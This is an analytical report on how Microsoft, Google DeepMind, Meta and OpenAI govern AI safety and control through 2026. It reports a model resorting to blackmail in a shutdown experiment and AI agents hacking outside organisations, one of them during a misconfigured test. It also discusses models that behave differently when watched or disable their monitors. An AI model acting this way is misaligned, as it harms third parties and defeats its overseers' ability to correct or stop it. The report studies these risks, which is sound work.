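Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* notes that the revised agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to build AGI by itself. In November 2025, shortly after signing the agreement, Microsoft announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, to be led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and now chief executive of Microsoft AI.

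In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman defined his goal as extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He preferred systems that address particular problems over "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". His first intended uses included help for doctors, research on clean energy and an AI companion that would help people learn, act and feel supported.

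There is a safety argument for this approach, since a specialised tool, such as a system that designs battery materials, has few ways to evade control. The argument is much weaker for the companion, which has to talk to anyone about anything. The approach also depends on specialised systems being good enough to sell. If customers can get better battery research from a rival's general-purpose model, Microsoft will have to either lose business or relax the limits. Suleyman rejected talk of a race, but he also wrote of "accelerating our path" towards solving global problems.

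Outsiders disagreed about Suleyman's motives. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about existential risk, a user who shared his essay in the post *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* found it "quite shocking" that it came from Microsoft. The user expected accusations of "safety washing" but thought Suleyman was honestly trying to grapple with the future. Another commenter objected to his slogan that humans matter more than AI, fearing he would use it to dismiss every ethical question about digital minds.

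### Nadella welcomes "deliberate pacing"

In June 2026, Nadella's public warnings were still mainly about the economy. He compared the arrival of AI to the early years of globalisation and worried that a few dominant models could damage whole industries (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). A week later he said that AI companies needed "social permission" and that the public would not tolerate talk of eliminating jobs (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*).

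On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay on pacing, Nadella wrote that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that he welcomed "deliberate pacing". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that he also supported embedded evaluators. But he didn't want a few companies to control the arrangements, and he wanted open models to flourish alongside closed ones.

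He explained what he meant by pace in a memo to employees the next evening. According to 凤凰网's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, he compared it to the research and testing that come before a release. He argued that as the risks rise, people should take as much time as they need, because otherwise they will lose their licence to operate anyway.

Nadella's proposal is milder than Amodei's. Amodei wants capabilities to improve more slowly, whereas a company could follow Nadella's advice by testing each finished model for longer while training the next one at full speed. Nadella's reason is partly commercial, but it might withstand pressure better than a purely moral one, since shareholders also want the company to keep its licence.

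Suleyman was more specific, telling Herrera (*Microsoft AI chief*, 2026) that it was time for the labs to coordinate by disclosing to responsible third parties how capable their models were. He wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join the safety pact that Altman had hinted at. He said there were still obstacles to embedding evaluators, such as finding a neutral outsider and agreeing on what the job would involve. He also dismissed an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. He called it "not really a helpful frame", though he was worried about creating "something that we can't control".

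### The draft code of conduct

On 14 September Microsoft published a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and asked for public comments over six weeks. It applies to the company's own family of models, called MAI. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The main restrictions concern control:

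- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown.
- It must not hide information from human auditors or disguise the record of its actions, and it must communicate in ways that people can understand.
- It may not widen its own task or adopt goals that nobody gave it.
- When it works alone, it must stop at an agreed point and get fresh authorisation before continuing.

The code also ranks the instructions a model receives, putting Microsoft's rules first, then those of the business that has built a product on the model, then the user's preferences. Text in files or on web pages and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default. Without such a rule, an agent could follow a command that an attacker had hidden on a web page.

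One clause in Microsoft's AI code of conduct addresses instrumental convergence, the argument that a system would resist shutdown to finish its task. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that under the code, a model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the rules. A model that had fully absorbed this would gain nothing by resisting shutdown. Microsoft wants its models to let people turn them off, whereas Asimov gave his robots a duty to protect themselves.

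Getting a model to absorb a code like Microsoft's is difficult. Anthropic wrote a constitution for Claude years before Microsoft drafted its code, and Claude still sometimes resorted to blackmail in the shutdown experiment. Written rules give trainers a goal and testers something to check, but they don't solve the alignment problem.

Microsoft and Anthropic also differ on whether a model could deserve moral consideration. Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain". Microsoft states that its AI is "not conscious", rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, and forbids its models to imitate consciousness or encourage emotional dependence. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Suleyman argued that the evidence doesn't justify giving models rights, and that doing so would make them harder to contain. The second reason would apply equally if models were conscious, so it isn't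 evidence that they aren't.

### What Microsoft gives up, and what it doesn't enforce

According to 虎嗅网's *微软开始强调“人类控制权”* (2026), a Chinese analysis, the code commits Microsoft to giving up some generality, autonomy or capability in its AI if control requires it, and the company rejects the pursuit of an all-purpose superintelligence that might get round safety constraints. Microsoft still expects AI to surpass people at most tasks within the next decade.

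Following the code could put Microsoft at a disadvantage. For example, an agent that reaches its stopping point at midnight has to wait until somebody wakes up to authorise more work, while a competitor's agent carries on. Microsoft has not faced this disadvantage yet, because its present models were not trained on the code. The company planned a revised version of the code for around the end of 2026, to guide the models it develops from 2027.

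Hennis, who advises businesses on AI rules, found other limits in the document. Microsoft calls it a north star and doesn't guarantee that its models will live up to it. The document doesn't change anyone's legal or contractual duties, and it doesn't automatically apply to other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. A programmer using GitHub Copilot might therefore get help from another company's model, which the document isn't meant to govern. Hennis advises customers to treat the document as evidence of Microsoft's intentions and not as a control.

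The exclusion of outside models is partly unavoidable, since Microsoft can't retrain a system that belongs to OpenAI. The Responsible AI Standard also covers platforms and applications that Microsoft deploys, so some of its rules still apply to these models. But Microsoft could refuse to host a model whose developer had not accepted similar restrictions, and the code doesn't commit the company to doing so.

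### Belief or product position

In August 2025, Microsoft released the first models it had developed entirely in-house, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*. A company that trains its own models has to do alignment work that a buyer can largely leave to the seller, such as deciding how the models should behave when somebody tries to switch them off. Microsoft, which is now both a developer and a deployer, separated the responsibilities of the two roles in its latest revision of the Standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

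Microsoft can also make money by helping customers control AI agents. 虎嗅网 argues that banks and hospitals won't trust agents with important work unless they can restrict them, inspect their actions and stop them at any time, and that Microsoft wants to supply the tools. Nadella's September memo fits this reading. In it, he discussed keeping AI under human control, then keeping customers in control of their own knowledge, and recommended Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, with its built-in safeguards.

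The evidence of a change in belief is weaker and mostly concerns urgency. Nadella had already accepted in February 2023 that runaway AI would be a real problem. In 2026, he also supported slowing down to prevent it. Suleyman gave a plausible reason for greater urgency. A few years earlier, he said, models had struggled to write one coherent sentence, and now they could write flawless code and break into computer systems. He called the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a warning shot".

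BNN Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had been working on the code for five to six months. Work therefore began in the spring, so the code was not a hurried response to that hack or to Amodei's essay. Suleyman's team was already trying to build superintelligence when the work began, so the timing is consistent with sincere concern, the needs of a new product, or both.

Both explanations are probably true. Training its own models gave Microsoft a practical reason to think about control, and the rapid progress of AI gave its leaders a reason to hurry. But if Microsoft were acting mainly out of belief, it would probably be putting more public pressure on OpenAI, whose agents carried out the hack and whose business brings Microsoft so much revenue. Instead, its strictest new rules apply to models it has not yet trained.

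## Google's and Meta's changing attention to safety

DeepMind's founders would sell their London laboratory only to a company that let an independent ethics board oversee any AGI they built, and they put this condition to both Google and Meta. Mark Zuckerberg balked, according to a passage from Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* that Lovely reproduces. Google agreed, and bought DeepMind in January 2014. Google thus acquired a laboratory that took the danger of AGI seriously. In 2016 Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. By 2026 both companies had published rules for AI that might escape human control, and Meta's were in some ways clearer about who decides.

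### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and they wanted the board because they thought AGI might be dangerous. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

Google never named the board's members. The only meeting that journalists have described took place in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk present. Four months later he helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor, and DeepMind's board faded away without publishing anything. The board had little to decide because DeepMind had no AGI, so Google could promise outside oversight of AGI without giving anything up. Not all of Google's leaders shared the concern of DeepMind's founders. Lovely reports that Larry Page, the co-founder who was running Google at the time, has privately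 called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist" and sees superintelligence as "just the next step in evolution".

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis had told staff in April that the talks were over. A council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the laboratory's ethics.

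Google had a reasonable case for refusing DeepMind legal independence. DeepMind had lost more than £400 million in 2019, and few owners would keep paying for a laboratory they couldn't direct. Independence might not have protected the founders' aims anyway. OpenAI's non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days.

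### Principles, a council and a paper

Google's employees achieved more than its ethics board. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. A few days later, on 7 June, Sundar Pichai published the company's AI Principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The principles therefore recorded a decision that staff had already forced on the company. Most of the document covered responsible AI issues such as fairness and privacy, but Google also promised to follow good practice in AI safety research and to keep its systems under human direction.

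In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on applying its AI principles. Employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it. The council could only have given advice and would have met just four times that year, so Google's product teams lost very little supervision.

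In December 2020, Google had a dispute over authority over research with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and several colleagues had written a paper on large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. They warned that such models consume a great deal of energy, repeat the prejudices in their training text and write so fluently that readers may think the models understand. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, saying that it ignored recent work on reducing these problems. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says that it fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of its systems.

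Whichever account of Gebru's departure is right, managers could block a paper about a product's risks, while the paper's authors had no similar power over the product. Gebru studied present harms rather than loss of control, but an alignment researcher who found something embarrassing in a Google model would have worked under the same managers.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. DeepMind had asked for independence two years earlier, but the merged laboratory now built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's products. Its safety researchers probably gained influence because they worked beside the people who trained those models, but they also became subject to product deadlines.

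Just over a year later the merged unit published a Frontier Safety Framework, built around "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Researchers test a model repeatedly to see whether it is approaching one. If it reaches one, the company is supposed to have a plan ready, such as guarding the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) more closely or restricting who can use it. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) set levels for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

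Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times since, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The second version added deceptive alignment, one of the older fears about superintelligence, in which a model appears to cooperate while it undermines human control. The third version described how the company explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 put misalignment and automated AI research into a single category, which makes sense because a misaligned system that does AI research could influence its successors.

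An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the latest revision an improvement overall. It criticised the new governance section as thin and noted that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement "with limited external accountability". Under the framework, a worried researcher can show that a model has crossed a published threshold, which puts her in a much stronger position than Gebru was in 2020, but people inside the company still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

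### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, the day it published the second version of the framework, Google also removed the list of forbidden applications, including the pledge on weapons, from its AI Principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

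A company can have good reasons to work with a democratic government's armed forces, especially if the contract would otherwise go to a less careful supplier. Still, Google's revision is a warning against relying on any company's published principles. Employees had treated the pledge as a settlement of the Maven dispute, but Google could withdraw it without anyone's consent. Google could withdraw its Frontier Safety Framework in the same way, except where a law requires the company to keep one.

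When Hassabis sold DeepMind, he and his co-founders reportedly insisted that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. By 2025 he was helping to explain why the parent company no longer ruled out military use.

### Meta's responsible AI team

Zuckerberg was confident early on because he expected machines to serve people by default. In the 2016 interview that Lovely quotes, he said they would do so "unless we really mess something up". On that view, a company needs good engineers but not a separate group to study loss of control.

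Facebook, as Meta was then called, needed help with the harms it was already causing. After the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused the data of millions of users, the company began to assemble a group to study the social effects of its algorithms. This group became the Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as whether the company's systems treated different groups of people fairly.

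*Business Insider* reported in 2023 that the team, which had existed since 2019, had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could put its ideas into practice. In November 2023 Meta broke the team up and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The company said they would continue to work on responsible AI.

Such a move lets safety staff work alongside product engineers, where they can catch a problem before anything is built around it. The same argument applied when Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team that year. However, those staff then report to a manager whose job is to launch the product, and they have no separate team to support them if they object. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and that the company's legal,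 policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved those rules. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Safety reviewers apparently had a say in the rules and used it badly, so giving them authority isn't enough on its own.

### Open weights and the judgement of risk

Meta's disbelief in the larger danger affected its business more directly through its Llama models. From 2023 it let people download the models' weights and called the models open source, although many people argue that the licence was too restrictive for that term.

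A company that sells access to a chatbot runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for suspicious accounts, change the model's behaviour or switch it off. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can do none of this, and users can retrain the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Anyone deciding whether to release weights therefore has to judge correctly beforehand what the worst user could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

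In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he thought open models were safer from accidental harm because more people could inspect them. For deliberate harm, he asked whether a model helped a criminal more than a search engine already did, and he expected large institutions with more computing power to keep small groups of criminals in check. He also had commercial reasons to favor open models, since Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, and he didn't want its products to depend on a competitor's technology.

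This reasoning requires the models to be fairly weak. If a model can teach a novice no more than the internet can, it does little harm in the wrong hands. Zuckerberg supplied that premise in April 2024, when he said that nothing in development for the next year came close to existential risk, and he was right. In the same interview he said that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing them was no longer responsible. His support for openness always depended on a low estimate of risk, so he could later change the policy without changing his principles.

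Meta first published conditions for developing and releasing its models in early 2025, in its Frontier AI Framework. It wrote the framework to fulfil international safety commitments it had signed in May 2024. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Meta said it would not release a model it rated a "high" risk unless it could reduce the risk, and would stop developing one it rated "critical".

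### Superintelligence becomes the goal

In the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang its Chief AI Officer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, Wang soon reorganised the staff again and required his personal approval for any new hire or transfer in the company's AI teams.

In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He also wrote, in language that was new for him, that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). One risk he named was that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". The letter was consistent with the condition he had set in 2024, but safety wasn't the only possible reason for caution. Meta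 was now spending enormous sums on researchers and computers, and competitors could study any model it gave away.

Meta made a more detailed change in April 2026, alongside a model called Muse Spark. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new version of Meta's framework and promised a published report on the risks of each major model. The new version has a section on loss of control, which is very close to the fear Zuckerberg had called hysterical. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world.

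Meta watches two safeguards that would have to fail before many AI disasters could happen, rather than trying to list every possible disaster. The safeguards are evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. Evaluation could fail because AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than anyone can test them, or because a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Monitoring could fail because a model disables its monitors or learns to avoid detection. The approach is sensible because testers can check whether a model behaves well only when watched, but they can't run a test of an outcome like human extinction.

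Meta's framework covers only catastrophes that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and Meta handles gradual harms through other processes. A slow handover of decisions to AI could therefore fall outside the framework, because each step may look fixable at the time.

The new framework covers more dangers than the old one, but its wording on the worst cases is softer. Meta previously wrote that it would stop developing a critical-risk model, but it now writes "develop with mitigations" and allows the work to continue if the catastrophic risk stays "within acceptable levels". It promises to protect such a model's weights from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The practical difference may be small, since the old framework also allowed Meta to go ahead once it had reduced the risk, but the new wording is less useful to an employee who wants to halt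 a dangerous project.

### Who decides at Meta

Under the framework, the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk rate each model's danger before engineers add safeguards. Afterwards, either official can ask for more tests, demand further protections or approve the model, but every deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director can therefore delay a release, a power the old Responsible AI team reportedly lacked.

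But the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, and Meta first gave the Chief AI Officer post to the man in charge of building superintelligence. An officer with both duties has to weigh a launch he wants against a risk someone else has found. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports also go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director, so either may read a complaint about their own decision.

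### A model gets out

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a test. The test was a security exercise in which the model had to break into a practice target. Meta told CBS News that Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, 2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter to Zuckerberg from the American senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026).

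Four months earlier, Meta had reported that the original Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a risk of loss of control. The incident doesn't refute that, because it involved a later version, and a model can break into a company while people are still able to switch it off. It does show that testing a model can be dangerous, since the damage happened during an evaluation and most of Meta's safeguards concern the decision to deploy.

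Blunt Rochester asked who at Meta could approve a test with weakened safeguards. Testers have good reason to weaken them, because they can't learn much about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But they then rely entirely on containment to prevent harm, so whoever approves such a test needs to be as careful, and have as much authority to refuse, as whoever approves a launch. She also asked whether Meta's staff had watched the test as it happened, and requested answers by 7 September.

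### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Five days after the disclosure, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He now accepted that people must keep control of superintelligence, but he rejected the usual remedy, arguing that no machine could be benevolent to everyone because people want different things. He saw the real danger as a single superintelligence, whether a company, a government or the AI itself controlled it. He told Axios, for *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others were discussing.

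His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person has such a lawyer, that person wins in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone has one, the courts become fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about computer security, where AI could help defenders repair every system.

The argument works well where attack and defence are evenly matched, as in a courtroom, where a judge and a set of rules govern both sides. It works less well for engineered diseases, because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a virus. Zuckerberg is less confident about biological risk, calling for "additional humility" and suggesting controls on dangerous materials. He also proposes to adjust Meta's strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, though that may be too late to protect some people.

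Zuckerberg reasons that people won't trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people come to use personal agents, alignment with individuals' interests will by then have been solved. He acknowledges that agents also need legal and safety limits. His inference conflicts with Meta's own framework, which lists models that behave well only under observation as a way of losing control. Billions of satisfied users would be good evidence that agents book flights correctly, but weak evidence of how they would behave if they could evade their monitors.

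Zuckerberg is unusually direct about AI that improves itself. He argues that any laboratory that declines to devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind, so Meta and others should build enough capacity to keep up while reserving "the significant majority" for people's own goals. The newsletter Sources described this as "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it". But Zuckerberg also imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. At that efficiency, a system using 1 percent of the world's computing power would slightly outmatch the other 99 percent. Reserving a majority for people would therefore help only if the improvement spread to their agents before the system could exploit its lead.

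He also writes that letting an AI direct its own goals isn't inherently harmful, provided the overall balance of power favours people. Microsoft took the opposite position a month later, when its draft code forbade models to adopt goals that nobody gave them. According to Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, pointed to the summer's hacks and asked what made Meta think it or anyone else could stay in control.

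With the essay, Meta also returned to open models. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to release those of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg had previously defended openness mainly by saying that the models were too weak to be dangerous, but he now argued that keeping powerful models private was the greater danger. That leaves less room for the condition he had set in 2024, because his new argument for sharing a model gets stronger as the model becomes more powerful.

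### Audits without a slowdown

When Amodei called for pacing in September, Zuckerberg declined to join him. He wrote on 15 September that every laboratory had both the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He mentioned legal liability, and said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months over safety and security. He added that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

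The delay is the best evidence that Meta will give something up for safety, though it comes from Zuckerberg's own account, and he credited the company as a whole rather than a safety team with the power to insist on a delay. It is also hard to reconcile with his August warning that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He could reply that Meta chose its own delay and that a personal agent isn't a frontier model. But if a careful company sometimes needs to delay a release for months, someone may have to make less careful companies do the same.

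His appeal to market incentives also doesn't account for harm to outsiders. Customers can abandon an agent that ignores their instructions, but the organisation that Meta's model hacked in August was not a customer testing an agent. Liability is a better answer for such victims, as long as they find out who attacked them and the company responsible can afford to pay for the damage.

In the same post, Zuckerberg did call for independent evaluators and outside advisers as part of ordinary development, according to 李's *扎克伯格拒绝放缓AI，而是呼吁“独立第三方评估”*. On 29 September he attended the signing of a voluntary accord at the White House and said the companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

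### The two companies in late 2026

A Launch Review forum within Google DeepMind approves the release of models, according to Google (2026). An AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, complements the forum. The forum can evidently withhold approval, and both bodies have a standing that the 2014 ethics board never had. However, their members come from inside the company or its parent's board, so they are more like the executive council that DeepMind got in 2021 than the independent overseers its founders had asked for.

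Meta has gone further on paper. In his August essay, Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He wrote that it wasn't in anyone's interest for him to be the sole decision-maker, and encouraged other companies to copy the arrangement. The directors have real authority because they can reject the criteria, but it is less clear that they can stop a particular release, since a review might come after the launch. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

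Google's and Meta's published frameworks are now fairly similar. Both cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and both allow the company to proceed once it judges its safeguards adequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' documents, found accountability provisions in all of them, so having such provisions no longer distinguishes a careful company. Meta names the officers who decide whether to proceed. Google DeepMind has had levels for dangerous autonomy since 2024, about two years before Meta added loss of control.

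Google keeps a clear lead in safety research. Its staff helped write the 2016 paper on accidents, and in April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page plan for preventing the misuse and misalignment of AGI. Meta's best-known safety work has been more practical, such as the free tools it released from late 2023 to help developers filter dangerous requests and test AI-written code for security holes. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's research for years before leaving at the end of 2025, didn't believe that AI would try to take over, so the company had little reason to study how to prevent it. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was working with other laboratories on safety, naming only Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

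## Measuring attention by staff, computing power and papers

Published rules like Google's and Meta's don't show how much work goes into following them. To estimate that, outsiders have to count things such as a company's safety staff, their teams, the computing power they use or the papers they write. Any of these numbers can rise while attention to safety falls. The best approach is to compare a company with its own past, using the same definition of safety, and check whether several measures move together. By that test, OpenAI's attention to controlling superhuman AI fell in 2024. The evidence for 2026 is mixed.

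### Staff

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) estimated how many people at the leading labs work on safety. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 full-time staff. That was 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 people employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI.

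Olson called this "a rough estimate", and Mentat points out that neither her counting method nor her definition of a safety job is known. Alignment researchers, policy advisers, people who attack a model to find its faults and staff who deal with abusive users do different work. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If Olson's total includes those figures, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have only about 170 between them. That would be surprisingly few for two labs with such large safety research programmes, and it may only mean that "safety" covers more jobs at OpenAI.

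The estimate is still a rough guide to scale. Even if Olson missed half of the safety staff, they would make up less than 7 percent of the workforce. But one count with an unknown method can't show whether the number is rising or falling.

Another method is to list the known safety teams and estimate their size from the research they produce. This makes the definition clearer, but it misses people who work on safety part of the time. If 500 product engineers each spend a tenth of their week on safety, they do the work of 50 full-time staff, but the count includes none of them.

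Moving people between teams causes a similar problem. Suppose a company moves 40 of its 60 safety staff to the groups that build its products. The safety team has shrunk by two-thirds, but all 60 people may be running the same tests as before, and the 40 who moved may now see each model earlier. Meta used this argument to defend breaking up its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft answered criticism of its own cuts by pointing to growth elsewhere.

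A count of job titles can just as easily overstate safety work. The 40 may keep their titles while their new managers gradually give them more launch work, so the count stays at 60 as the safety work shrinks. A company can also appear to have expanded its safety staff by renaming its spam-removal staff "safety". It helps to find out who sets these people's tasks, who decides on their promotion and whether any of them can delay a release.

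Departures are easier to observe than transfers because people often announce them. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August of that year. The net loss may have been smaller, since the company may have hired replacements. People who leave may also continue the same work elsewhere in the industry, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the industry as a whole may lose fewer safety staff than a single company does. Still, new recruits can't quickly replace the experience and influence of half a specialist group.

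*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left the company. A single departure hardly changes a headcount, but outsiders depend on transparency work when they try to measure a company's attention to safety.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work often enough that people now track it by the names of teams. Four of them closed or split up between 2024 and 2026:

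- **Superalignment (July 2023 to May 2024).** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led this team with Leike. OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team had about 25 members left when both leaders resigned, and OpenAI reassigned them within the company, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.
- **AGI Readiness (closed October 2024).** Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI, partly over limits on what he could publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. Other departments absorbed his team.
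- **Mission Alignment (2024 to February 2026).** This team of seven was supposed to keep the development of AGI true to OpenAI's founding mission of benefiting humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and became the company's "chief futurist", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.
- **Preparedness (late 2023 to July 2026, though OpenAI denies that it closed).** The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, in what the company called streamlining.

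When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe.

The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said separate leaders handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, and all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had described much the same division of work. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a headcount would have shown no change.

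OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work before, so a count of team closures could include Preparedness twice. The team lost its first head in July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning, and its second in early 2025. OpenAI then said that several teams were sharing the work and that an internal Safety Advisory Group was responsible for governance. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and about five months later he moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

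The arguments over dispersal resemble those about Meta's Responsible AI team. In favour of dispersal, The Next Web adds that a central safety team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams. Critics reply that no single team now has a complete view. The timing made them more suspicious, because OpenAI was preparing to go public and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

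Which side is right depends on the type of work. Engineers need someone to test a model for biological risks before they launch it, so a tester can do that job well in a product group. Superalignment studied systems that didn't exist yet, and no product group was waiting for its results. Once OpenAI dispersed its researchers, more urgent tasks could easily displace their research. The end of Superalignment is therefore stronger evidence of declining attention than the division of Preparedness.

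The critics' point about the whole picture matters most for dangers that span several subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to evade the people supervising its research. Jain can bring the work on these dangers together if she has enough staff and authority. Someone at OpenAI evidently had the authority to slow its next model in early August 2026, after the company found that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, but the decision is better evidence of the company's attention to safety than an organisation chart is.

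### The 20 percent promise

AI researchers need time on specialised chips to train and test models, and that time is in short supply. Product teams can't use the hours that go to safety experiments, so the way a company divides its computing power is a good measure of its priorities, if the company discloses it.

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured after that date, and the company was growing fast, but many people took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had.

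Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and then used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years, or 1,500 altogether. The amount promised depends heavily on how one reads the sentence:

| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all computing power used |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, once | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
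| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 300 | 20% |

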